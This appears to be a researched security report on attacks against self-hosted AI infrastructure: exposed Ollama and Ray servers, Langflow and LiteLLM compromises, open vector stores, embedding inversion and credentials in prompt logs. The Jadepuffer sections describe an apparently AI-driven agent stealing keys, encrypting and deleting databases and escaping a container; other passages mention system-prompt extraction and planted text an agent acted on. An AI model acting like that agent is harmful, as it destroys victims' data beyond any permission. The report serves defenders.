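Nobody had confirmed an attack when the flaw became public. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 4 May, and NewMaxx knew of no confirmed victims as of 10 May. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in Ollama's log. NewMaxx therefore advises anyone whose older server was reachable from the internet for a meaningful time to assume that its keys and recent conversations have leaked.

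Any copy of Ollama updated since late February has the fix. The project had reached version 0.40.17 by 21 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), so the servers still at risk are those that nobody has updated for nine months. These probably include forgotten test machines.

pkg.go.dev (2026), a directory of software written in Go, lists several other Ollama flaws that let an attacker crash the server. A flaw in the Windows updater could give an attacker control of a computer even if its Ollama server accepted only local connections. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the updater did not check that an update really came from Ollama. Someone who could tamper with the updater's connection could supply their own program, and a second flaw could make that program run at every login. This attack is much harder than sending requests to an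 open port. There was still no fix as of 10 May, more than three months after researchers reported the problem, so Windows users were advised to update Ollama promptly but switch off automatic updates.

### Copied code that gives attackers control

Bleeding Llama lets an attacker read memory. A remote code execution flaw is worse, because it lets an attacker run programs on the machine. The attacker can then read prompts as they arrive, take any key the server uses, and try to reach other systems on the company's network.

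In 2025 Oligo Security described a series of such flaws in inference servers from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Large models often run as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that have to exchange data. The affected programs used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and pickle, a standard Python format for saving data. A pickled message can contain instructions as well as data, and Python runs them when it loads the message. Anyone who could send a message to one of these internal connections could therefore run code on the server.

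Oligo found that developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another, sometimes line for line, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) traces it to Meta's software for running its Llama models (CVE-2024-50050). Meta's fix did not repair the copies, so each project had to find and fix its own. An administrator who had read about Meta's flaw would not have known that another company's server contained the same code.

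These connections are meant for the server's own processes and usually use a different port from the one for prompts, so a count of servers that respond to prompts can't show how many were open to this attack. An API key on the main port wouldn't prevent the attack if the internal port was reachable and had no authentication of its own.

After Oligo's report, Orca Security found more flaws in SGLang caused by unsafe use of pickle. Attackers could exploit some of them over a network. Another, CVE-2026-3989, was in a debugging tool and required an operator to open a malicious file. Orca sees this as a sign that the SGLang codebase uses pickle unsafely throughout. Developers can fix each flaw individually, but to prevent new ones they would have to stop using pickle for untrusted data.

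### Ray and the argument over defaults

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines and runs the programs users send it. By default, it accepted programs from anyone who could reach it, without a login. This behaviour is listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes that it is a flaw.

In 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting open Ray clusters, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. In November 2025 it saw attackers exploit the same weakness again. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers took over clusters around the world and added them to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. The botnet could spread by itself between clusters.

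Anyscale maintains that Ray belongs inside a trusted network, as its documentation states. Ray is designed to run the code that users send, and it would still do so if they had to log in first. On this view, an operator who puts Ray on the public internet has made a configuration mistake. Critics reply that software that can give a stranger control of a whole cluster should not ship without a login, and that an insecure default is a flaw even if the documentation warns about it.

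The attacks support Anyscale on one point, because the attackers came in through clusters they could reach from outside. A firewall that blocked outside access would have stopped them, so operators who followed the documentation were safe from this route.

Anyscale's argument may settle who was at fault, but the documentation did not stop operators from exposing their clusters. Although the warning about trusted networks was public and the 2024 campaign was widely reported, attackers still found enough open clusters to build a botnet more than a year later. A self-spreading botnet also makes it less safe to trust an internal network, because an infected machine inside the firewall can attack any Ray cluster it can reach.

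Ollama accepts only local connections by default, which is safer, but thousands of its servers are still open because operators often need to reach them from another machine and Ollama has no login. Open WebUI requires a login unless the operator disables it, and the Intruder scan found almost no instances that were open to anyone. The comparison is imperfect because people expect a login page on a website and may not expect one on a model server. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that requiring a login by default prevents many accidental exposures.

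Sources also disagree about whether Ollama's missing authentication is a flaw. pkg.go.dev lists it as a vulnerability, whereas NewMaxx describes it as documented behaviour that operators must deal with themselves. The label matters because many companies look for vulnerable software by comparing their installed versions with a list of fixed versions. When the first ShadowRay attacks came to light, Ray had no fixed version, so an administrator could have applied every available update and still left the cluster open to anyone who found it.

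## How are agent frameworks and AI gateways attacked?

An attacker who gets into an open model server gains computing time and whatever is in its memory. Agent frameworks and AI gateways are more valuable targets because, to work, they have to store keys to databases, cloud accounts and paid models. Agent frameworks are also built to run code. With most software, an attacker who gets past the login still has to find a way to make the server run a program, but an agent framework already has a function for that, and a login check may be its only protection.

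### Two flaws in Langflow

Langflow users can edit the Python code behind each block of a flow. Hackread's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited, Warns CISA* calls this "remote code execution as a feature", available to anyone who has logged in. Langflow also has an endpoint that checks edited code for mistakes. In versions before 1.3.0, this endpoint executed code while checking it and did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run Python code on it.

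The flaw was published as *CVE-2025-3248* on 7 April 2025. On 5 May, CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, so the first attacks came no later than four weeks after publication, and possibly much sooner.

A password on the Langflow editor did not prevent the attack, because the vulnerable endpoint did not require authentication. Every reachable instance older than 1.3.0 was therefore exposed to the flaw, not just the few that Intruder found without a login.

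A second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public on 17 March 2026. Langflow lets an owner publish a flow for visitors without accounts, so the endpoint that builds public flows deliberately requires no login. But the endpoint also accepted a visitor's own version of the flow and ran any code in it on the server. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of the feature, so the safer repair was to stop accepting code from visitors.

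Attackers began trying to exploit CVE-2026-33017, a critical remote code execution flaw in Langflow, about 20 hours after its disclosure. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC and that one of Sysdig's decoys recorded the first attempt at 16:04 the next day. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the endpoint and explained the mistake in enough detail to build one. Requests from the first four addresses, probably all sent by one operator, only tested whether the flaw worked. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first successful theft of sensitive data came just under 25 hours after the advisory. That attacker copied a decoy's environment variables and searched for databases and settings files.

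Sysdig set up these decoys after the advisory came out, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere, and it saw only six attacking addresses in 48 hours. Still, Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a security update at about 20 days, and even a company several times faster would have been too late. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 26 March, according to CipherWatch's *Langflow RCE CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within 20 Hours, Added to CISA KEV* (2026). A company that waited for the listing therefore gave attackers more than a week to exploit the flaw.

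Ollama released a fix for Bleeding Llama without making clear to users that it was urgent, whereas Langflow's users learned of the danger at the same time as attackers did. Neither approach protects an operator who updates once a month.

Updating Langflow fixes one flaw at a time. A firewall, or a reverse proxy that requires its own login for every path, would have kept strangers away from both endpoints before anyone knew about either flaw. An operator who needs public flows can't block strangers entirely, but can run those flows on a separate installation that has no valuable keys.

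### Jadepuffer's first attack

In July 2026 Sysdig described two attacks by an operator it named Jadepuffer. Both began by exploiting the 2025 Langflow flaw, more than a year after the fix. Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out both attacks.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent first searched the Langflow server for model provider keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It then copied Langflow's own database, which contained user records and stored credentials. On the internal network, it found a file store that still accepted the default password, and it took another set of keys from there. It also left a scheduled task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

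The damage happened on a different machine, a production server running a MySQL database and Nacos, Alibaba's software for storing other programs' settings. The agent logged in to the database as administrator, encrypted all 1,342 settings records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. The encryption key was random, and the agent's code displayed it once without saving it or sending it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying. According to a comment in the code, the attacker had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

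Clark presents the Langflow server as the attacker's route to the database server, but Sysdig never saw where the agent got the database administrator's password. The database also accepted connections from the internet, so anyone with that password could have logged in without going through Langflow. The case is good evidence that attackers look for the keys in an agent framework right away and use a compromised framework as a base for attacking other machines, but it doesn't show that keys stolen from Langflow led to the loss of the databases.

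The Langflow server may also have been a decoy. Clark mentions planted text that the agent read and acted on, and writes that one stolen file ended up inside a "jail", which could mean a honeypot. However, Clark never calls the Langflow server a honeypot, and says the database server belonged to a real victim.

The evidence that an AI agent was at work is fairly strong. Thirty-one seconds after failing to log in to an administrator account it had created, the agent sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account and created a working one. A person would struggle to diagnose the fault and write that correction so quickly. The code was also full of comments explaining the choice of targets, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. It is harder to tell how much a person directed the agent, since Sysdig could not see its instructions. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first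 agentic ransomware operation* points out that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account of the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

Whether a person or a model sent the commands matters little to the defender, because all the techniques were old. Updating Langflow would have kept the attacker off the first server. Blocking internet access to the database's administrator account would have protected the second, even though the attacker had the password. An AI agent does change the cost of trying an attack. If it can work through years of old flaws for very little money, attackers are less likely to pass over a neglected server as not worth the effort.

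### Ransomware for trained models

Less than three weeks after publishing its first account, Sysdig reported that Jadepuffer had returned to the same Langflow server, this time with a ransomware program called ENCFORGE. According to Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, ENCFORGE encrypts about 180 file types, including the common formats for trained models, training data and embedding indexes.

Langflow was running in a container that had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to give Docker instructions. The container could not confine the attacker, because any program that can use the socket can have Docker start a new container with full access to the host machine's disk. The agent wrote and corrected scripts until one did this, in under six minutes.

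Whether the agent encrypted any files is uncertain, although Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, states that it ran the encryption on the host. The ransomware is clearly built to destroy models, but Clark names no organisation that lost one and gives no count of encrypted files. The agent had failed to download the ransomware, and the final script copies the program from the folder where it was missing. If the server was a decoy, it also held no real model.

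Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model after such an attack would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and engineering time, and more if the training data was on the same machine. The company would face that full cost only if it had no usable backup. A trained model is a set of files, so an offline copy can restore it, and the company loses only the training done since that copy was made. Clark's claim that backups often can't restore an encrypted production model is therefore too strong. A company that runs an unmodified public model can download it again.

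Clark recommends keeping offline or unalterable copies of models and denying Langflow access to the Docker socket, which it doesn't need. Denying that access would have blocked the escape the agent built, even on a server with the old flaw.

### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM's developers distribute it through PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers install software. On 24 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Victims installed the malicious code themselves, so TeamPCP, unlike Jadepuffer, did not need a server it could reach from the internet.

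Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to the security scanner Trivy, which TeamPCP had compromised on 19 March. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically in the system that builds and publishes their software. The compromised scanner gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. Berri AI, the company behind LiteLLM, confirmed this was the cause, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*.

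The rest happened within hours. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives these times for 24 March, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | TeamPCP publishes version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | TeamPCP publishes version 1.82.8, with a more aggressive way of starting the malware |
| 11:48 | Researchers at FutureSearch discover the compromise |

FutureSearch noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until the researchers' system crashed. A more careful version might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that the malicious versions were available for about three hours in total before PyPI quarantined them, and that LiteLLM usually has 3.4 million downloads a day. Spread evenly over the day, that makes about 425,000 downloads in three hours. The number of infected machines was probably far smaller,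 because many of those downloads would have been older versions and automated systems often download the same package again and again.

The malware looked for cloud credentials, server login keys, cryptocurrency wallets, and the settings files where developers often keep passwords. The second version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, as OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* explains. Installing LiteLLM for one experiment could therefore expose the credentials for every other project on the same laptop.

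The simplest protection was to specify an exact, older version of LiteLLM, so that the installer did not fetch a new one automatically. A rule against installing any release less than a few days old would also have worked, since the two malicious releases were available for only hours. Blocking incoming connections or setting a strong master key would not have helped, but limits on outgoing traffic could have stopped the stolen data from leaving. A gateway that could contact only a fixed list of model providers would not have been able to reach the attackers' address, which a person reading the network log might have overlooked because it resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's developers could also have run the scanner separately from the step that held the publishing credentials.

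Removing the malicious version of LiteLLM does not make the stolen keys safe again. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* cites advice from the software security company Sonatype to replace every credential that the malware could have read, look for anything else it installed, and in many cases rebuild the machine. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* lists 1.82.6 as the last version known to be clean, but operators who went back to it and stayed there still had the database flaw CVE-2026-42208, which LiteLLM fixed only in 1.83.7.

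### Personal agents and tool servers

A personal agent such as OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's files and online accounts. If strangers can reach its controls without a login, they can give it instructions that it will carry out with the owner's permissions. The danger of an exposed MCP server depends on its tools. A server that looks up public train times exposes almost nothing, while one that can run commands or read a customer database may be as dangerous as an open Langflow instance.

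Attackers are known to use both Langflow flaws, but for MCP servers the available measurements mostly show that people are looking for them.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. In four weeks from late October 2026, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The text gives 2,161 as the number of requests that probed for MCP servers, but the accompanying table gives it as the number of addresses. The table is more likely correct, because it also puts these probes at 1.4% of all requests, which would be about 6,000. If so, about one address in five looked for an MCP server, more than three times as many as tried to use a model without permission. The decoys did not imitate MCP servers, so the study recorded no break-ins to them, and its figures can't show how many real ones are open. The figures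 are consistent with the separate campaign against MCP servers that Pillar Security noticed at the start of the year.

In October 2026, the security company Sekoia published results from a decoy that imitated a company's installation of the workflow tool Flowise. One attacker stole the credentials stored there, then gave the agent real-world reconnaissance material and tried to use it as an assistant for further attacks. An exposed agent can therefore be useful to an attacker even if its owner has removed every valuable key. The owner pays for the model, and the attacker's questions come from the owner's account. This was one attacker on one decoy, so it doesn't show how common such use is.

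### What one gateway key opens

A gateway involves several kinds of key, and a thief gains far more from some than from others.

Suppose a company has accounts with three model providers and gives each of its 20 teams a virtual key with a $500 monthly budget. A thief who steals one key can use every model available to that team, which may include models from all three providers. But the gateway stops the requests when the budget runs out, so the company loses at most $500 that month. The administrator can cancel the key without interrupting the other 19 teams.

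If the thief gets the three provider keys instead, they can send requests directly to the providers, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs. Only the limits at each provider still apply, and these hardly slowed the thief in the Wiz case. To stop the thief, the administrator has to replace the key at every provider and then update the gateway. Until that is done, the 20 teams may have no working models.

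The master key can be as valuable as all the provider keys together, and Wiz found that some operators never change the default one. Someone who has it may be able to issue new virtual keys with no spending limit. If there is no separate salt key, they may also be able to decrypt the provider keys in a stolen copy of the database. An attacker who can run code on the gateway can get the provider keys without the master key, which is partly why the LiteLLM malware was so dangerous.

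An intruder who controls a gateway can also change the answers and tool requests that the company's applications receive. Lenhard recorded attempts to replace the model that a single decoy was serving. Replacing the model at a gateway could affect every application in the company.

Stored text is also at risk. Some providers keep uploaded files or past responses so that customers can retrieve them later, and an attacker may be able to download them with a stolen provider key that has the right permissions. If the gateway also stores prompts, anyone who logs in with the master key can read all 20 teams' prompts.

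## What does an exposed vector store give away?

An open vector store usually gives away the documents themselves, in plain text. The store normally keeps this text alongside the embeddings because a language model needs it to answer questions. Some developers assume instead that the store holds only embeddings, which look like meaningless numbers to an outsider.

### How a contract becomes searchable

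Before the contract assistant can use a contract, the company's software splits it into passages, so that a search can return one clause instead of forty pages. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 or 1,536 in some common models). The software saves the embedding with the text of the passage and metadata such as the file name and the customer's name.

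If a vector store doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can copy every record without running a search. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* describes reading such records through the products' ordinary interfaces.

Operators of self-hosted Qdrant have to set a key themselves. Qdrant's cloud service has authentication on by default, according to Chaffee (2024), in *Response to CVE-2024-3829*. Chroma no longer has a built-in login, so its operators need a reverse proxy or a private network. Orca Security still advises them to enable authentication, but that advice is out of date. Orca gives the same advice for Milvus and Weaviate, and warns that many vector stores ship with authentication disabled. Operators of Milvus or Weaviate should therefore check the setting before loading any documents.

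ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-45829, that could let a stranger run code on an exposed Chroma server, so exposure can put more than the server's text at risk.

### What researchers found in open stores

The security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases on the internet in April 2025 and tried to read each one. It could read data from 406 (35%) without a login. The rest either required a login or were empty, so the total without a login was probably higher than 406. Most of the 406 contained little beyond experiments. Some supplied data to real chatbots, including several for hotels and rented flats in India, where the text was meant for the public anyway. One database held customer support chats that its owner had loaded to improve a chatbot's answers.

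The most serious leak came from My Jedai, a small Russian company whose customers build chatbots from their own files. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) reports that My Jedai's database had 341 collections of documents. One contained survey answers and email addresses from 571 people in a programme that Canva, an Australian design company, runs for designers. Others contained chats from Russian technology companies, with links to shared files that anyone with the link could open. UpGuard could not explain how Canva's survey had ended up on a Russian company's server in Estonia, but once the file left Canva's systems, Canva's access controls no longer protected it. My Jedai secured the database within a day of being warned.

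BetaNews' *Publicly available GenAI development apps open to exploitation* (2024) reported in August that Legit Security had searched several products and found about 30 servers with corporate or private data, including private email, financial records and job applicants' CVs. Orca gives no totals, but it describes an open store that held a company's support tickets. Customers had shared working passwords in the tickets, and Orca's researchers used these to log in to customers' accounts on other services.

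Strangers may also be able to change what a store contains. UpGuard demonstrated this by replacing a chatbot's documents with ones that sent users to an attacker's site. Legit Security found a medical chatbot's patient database open to such changes. The company also warns that an attacker could alter only the embeddings. The text would then look correct to anyone who checked it, but the chatbot would retrieve it for the wrong questions.

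Customers of a hosted vector store depend on the security of the host's credentials as well as their own. Antipov (2026) reports in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* that attackers entered Qdrant's cloud in late November 2026 with stolen credentials meant for internal automation. They then obtained credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. Qdrant noticed the intrusion on 3 December. As of 6 December, nobody had established that the attackers copied any customer's documents. Qdrant could not rule out the theft of customers' names and email addresses, because it had not logged reads of its user directory.

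### Would it be safe to store only embeddings?

A company could keep the text elsewhere and leave only embeddings and document numbers in the vector store. A thief would then have to work out the text from the embeddings, which researchers call embedding inversion.

An embedding is easily large enough to hold a short text. A list of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, while 32 tokens (about 24 words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 need only about 480 bits. This doesn't prove that an embedding model preserves every word.

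Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, gave the first strong demonstration of inversion. Suppose a stolen embedding came from the sentence "The customer may leave after twelve months." Their attack, vec2text, works like this:

1. A model trained for the purpose reads the embedding and writes a guess, perhaps "A client can cancel after one year."
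2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. The attacker compares the two embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.
4. A second trained model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the similarity stops improving.

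The attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly when it repeatedly corrected its guess, whereas a single guess worked poorly. The attack also recovered full names from clinical notes.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same attack against two commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The figures for Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%. The drop from 92% does not show that newer models are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed at most five corrections. In the same test, the attack recovered only 11.1% of the general prompts from GTR-base, an older model that Morris and colleagues had also attacked.

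Training the attack on OpenAI's embedding model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. The training data was public web text, so the attacker needed nothing from a victim beforehand. Once trained, the attack can be reused against any company with the same embedding model.

### Longer passages

Stored passages are usually longer than 80 characters, and inversion is much less accurate on longer text. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested it on embeddings of Wikipedia extracts cut to 512 characters. The average ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order and is 1 for identical texts, was 0.207. The attack scored about 0.07 even on embeddings that noise had wiped out, because any fluent English shares some words with the original. Repeated correction, which had made the 2023 result possible, added almost nothing, since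 the first pass reached 98.4% of the final score.

A thief would therefore get the subject of a passage and some fragments of its text, and those fragments can be sensitive. The attack recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from 98 biographies of living people. It recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes until the researchers retrained it on medical text.

The attack is least effective at recovering arbitrary strings. In 1,000 synthetic patient records, it recovered about half of the surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. An API key is also an arbitrary string, so current attacks probably couldn't recover one from an embedding. That is an advantage over storing the text, from which a thief can copy the key.

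### Unknown embedding models

Vec2text works only if the attacker knows which embedding model the victim used and can run texts through it. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that needs no separate training for each embedding model, and reports that it leaked information from over 80% of a sample of emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. The attack in *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, where earlier attacks needed at least 100,000. Needing fewer pairs helps mainly against private models, because anyone can make pairs for a commercial model by paying to use it.

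Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that an attacker may not need the victim's model at all. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a pile of embeddings from an unknown model and another that the attacker makes with a known model from different texts. It trains a translator so that:

- the translated embeddings are hard to tell apart from the known model's own;
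- translating an embedding there and back returns roughly the original;
- passages that were close together stay close together.

This can work because different embedding models arrange meanings in similar patterns. It is a little like lining up two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. The attacker can then use an existing inversion method on the translated embeddings.

For some pairs of models, this revealed information about 80% of the 50 Enron emails tested, as judged by a language model. The standard was low. In one example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a garbled mention of an upcoming expense statement. The method also needs a lot of data. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, the translator matched 81% of test passages to the right counterpart among 8,192, but with 10,000 embeddings it matched only 1%. Both training sets came from the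 same collection of Wikipedia-based text, whereas a real thief might have to match a company's contracts against quite different text.

Chakraborttii and colleagues also claim that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's embedding model, but their evidence is weak. They used other models to measure how similar the finished reconstructions were to the originals, which doesn't test whether the attack works on those models' embeddings. When they tried the attack on OpenAI embeddings, it scored 0.020.

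### Can a defence make embeddings safe?

Chakraborttii and colleagues tried several defences on their Wikipedia extracts. In the table, a score near 0.07 means the attack produced little more than generic text.

| Defence | Reconstruction score | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | |
| Compression to 8 bits per number | 0.193 | Hardly any protection |
| Compression to 1 bit per number | 0.123 | Partial protection; rarely used |
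| Lightest random noise tested | 0.083 | Search finds only 55.8% of the right results |
| Secret rotation | 0.073 | Score returns to 0.215 if the attacker has the key |
| Encryption with the key destroyed | 0 | Search can no longer use the embeddings |

Adding enough noise to stop this attack also ruins the search. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) similarly finds that only very small amounts of noise leave a store usable. It also dismisses a proposal to multiply every embedding by a secret number. Multiplying changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so the attacker can undo it by rescaling every embedding to length 1.

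A secret rotation is more promising because it changes the individual numbers but keeps all the distances between embeddings, so search works as before. But the company has to keep the key off the server that holds the store, because an intruder who takes over that server could otherwise reverse the rotation. Rotated embeddings also look much like the output of an unknown embedding model, so a translator like vec2vec might be able to undo the rotation without the key.

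Storing only embeddings would reduce what a thief gets, especially credentials, but none of these defences makes it safe to leave a searchable store open.

### Lost access rights

Copying contracts into a vector store does not copy their folder's permissions. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, points out that similarity measures how well a passage fits a question, not who may read it. A trainee who asks about notice periods could be shown a clause from the chief executive's employment contract.

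To prevent this, the application has to exclude passages the employee isn't allowed to read before it ranks the rest. Eric warns against searching the whole shared store and removing forbidden results afterwards. The software that loads documents must also copy each file's permissions into the metadata and update that copy when the folder's permissions change. Even then, a filter in the application won't stop a stranger who connects directly to an open store.

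### Incomplete deletion

Deleting a contract from its folder does not delete the passages from it in the vector store. In an experiment Eric describes, a model kept reading a withdrawn document until someone rebuilt the collection.

Deleting the passages from the store may not be enough either. Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 records into Chroma and deleted 500. Chroma no longer returned the deleted records, but they extracted all 500 embeddings from its files on disk. They got the same result with FAISS, a search library, because the type of index they tested has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after a deletion, which suggests that it also keeps old embeddings, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because of its file format. An open port alone would not be enough for this attack, because the attacker needs the files themselves, perhaps from a stolen backup or through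 an insider.

The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings when a user asks for deletion and then destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. They prefer this to rebuilding the index, because a thief may have copied the old index before the rebuild. But their method has the same weakness, since a thief could copy the embeddings before the deletion request, while they are still readable. Any backup made before then still contains them, probably with the original text, until someone deletes the backup.

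## Why do prompt and response logs hold credentials and personal data?

A company chooses which documents to load into a vector store, but its prompt logs collect whatever employees type, its applications attach and its agents read. Most of that text isn't sensitive, but one log can hold a customer's unpaid invoices, a colleague's sick note and the password to the production database, and the company may not know that any of them are there.

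### What people paste

People give a model the material they are working on. An employee who wants a letter translated has to supply the letter, usually with a name and address at the top. A programmer who wants to know why a script can't connect to a database pastes in the script, and the line that fails may be the one with the password. Removing such details first is extra work and sometimes removes whatever is causing the problem.

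*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. An automatic detector found personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People making these requests probably don't think they are disclosing anything.

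Security testers also paste credentials into prompts, although they should know the risk better than most. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, analysed logs from CAI, an open-source agent framework for security testing. In the typical leak, a tester pasted a block of settings containing several keys, followed by a short instruction to continue from a failed run. Testers also pasted captured web traffic containing session tokens, which let anyone who has them act as the logged-in user. Mayoral-Vilches writes that testers knowingly accept this risk to stay competitive, but the logs don't show their reasons.

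### What applications and agents add

An employee who asks about a customer's contract may type only one sentence, but the company's software adds contract clauses and invoices to the prompt. A customer service assistant works the same way, so its log will contain customer records even if every customer is careful about what they type.

Developers sometimes put secrets into the system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examined system prompts that the researchers had extracted from applications. Of these prompts, 4.7% contained material such as private documents, 2.9% contained a developer's personal details, and 1.6% contained "access secrets", which include private network addresses as well as API keys. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had written the key for a map service into the system prompt.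 Applications normally send the system prompt with every request, so a key like that can turn up in the log of every conversation. The percentages may be too high for applications in general, since a developer who leaves a prompt easy to extract may also be careless about its contents.

Coding agents add far more to these logs than people do. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish them, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine per prompt. Many of those calls return text that the developer never typed and may never have read. For example, the agent might open a settings file to see which database a program uses, or run a command that prints all the machine's environment variables. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a credential printed this way enters the model's context (the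 text it works from), and that existing secret detectors for source code don't cover this route.

Agents also have access to many keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed API keys or access tokens. Developers often keep these in a configuration file that the agent can open. Some of the keys in the CAI logs belonged to people other than the testers, because agents had downloaded web pages with those keys in the code. A company's prompt log can therefore contain credentials from organisations the company has never dealt with.

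### Why developers keep the full text

A model that gives a wrong answer usually produces no error message, unlike ordinary software, which often reports the faulty line of code when it fails. The server records the request as a success.

Suppose the contract assistant wrongly tells an employee that a customer owes nothing. The vector store may have returned last year's fee schedule, the billing system may have returned another customer's invoices, or the model may have misread a clause. The cost, timing and token counts could look the same in all three cases. A developer needs the retrieved passages, the tool output and the response to tell them apart. Asking again may not help, because the model can answer differently and the invoices may have changed.

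A company that never records the full text of requests will struggle to repair its assistant, but developers mostly need the text of requests that went wrong, and only until they have fixed the problem. Logging software commonly records every request, and some, including LiteLLM, deletes nothing until someone sets a retention period. Developers also copy interesting failures into an evaluation set, a collection of test cases that they rerun whenever they change the model or its instructions. A customer's complaint can stay in the set for years because it makes a good test.

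### Where the copies end up

Mayoral-Vilches notes that the provider is only the most visible recipient of a prompt. The agent's own log and any monitoring, debugging or evaluation systems may also keep the prompt. Employees and routine maintenance create more copies.

| Place | How the text gets there | Why people overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | The application saves the conversation, or writes out a request that failed | Error logs often have different readers and retention periods from chat histories |
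| Traces | A monitoring tool records each step with its tool output | The tool may run on another company's servers |
| Gateway database | An administrator turns on prompt storage | Someone may turn it on for one investigation and forget it |
| Evaluation set | A developer copies real conversations into test cases | It looks like test data and may sit in a code repository |
| Provider's abuse monitoring | The provider keeps prompts to look for misuse | The customer usually can't see or delete this copy |
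| Support tickets | An employee pastes a bad answer or attaches a trace | The ticket system has its own users and its own suppliers |
| Backups | Scheduled jobs copy the databases | Deleting the original leaves the backup untouched |
| Transcripts on laptops | A coding agent saves its sessions to the developer's disk | Central retention rules don't reach the laptop |

Running a model locally removes the provider's copy but none of the others. Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and its own security models, received logs of sessions with locally run Ollama models because the CAI framework collected them. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the company, nevertheless argues that a privately hosted model is the only way to keep both the productivity and the confidentiality.

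A few kinds of log are public from the start. On public repositories, GitHub's cloud agent platform shows every task, session and log to anyone, and *AgentLogs* (2026) used this access to build a dataset without asking developers to opt in. The developers had already published their code, but they may not have expected to publish the agent's command output as well.

### One secret in 36 requests

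A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an agent commonly resends the whole conversation each time, with the newest message or tool result at the end. A log of full requests therefore contains the early parts many times.

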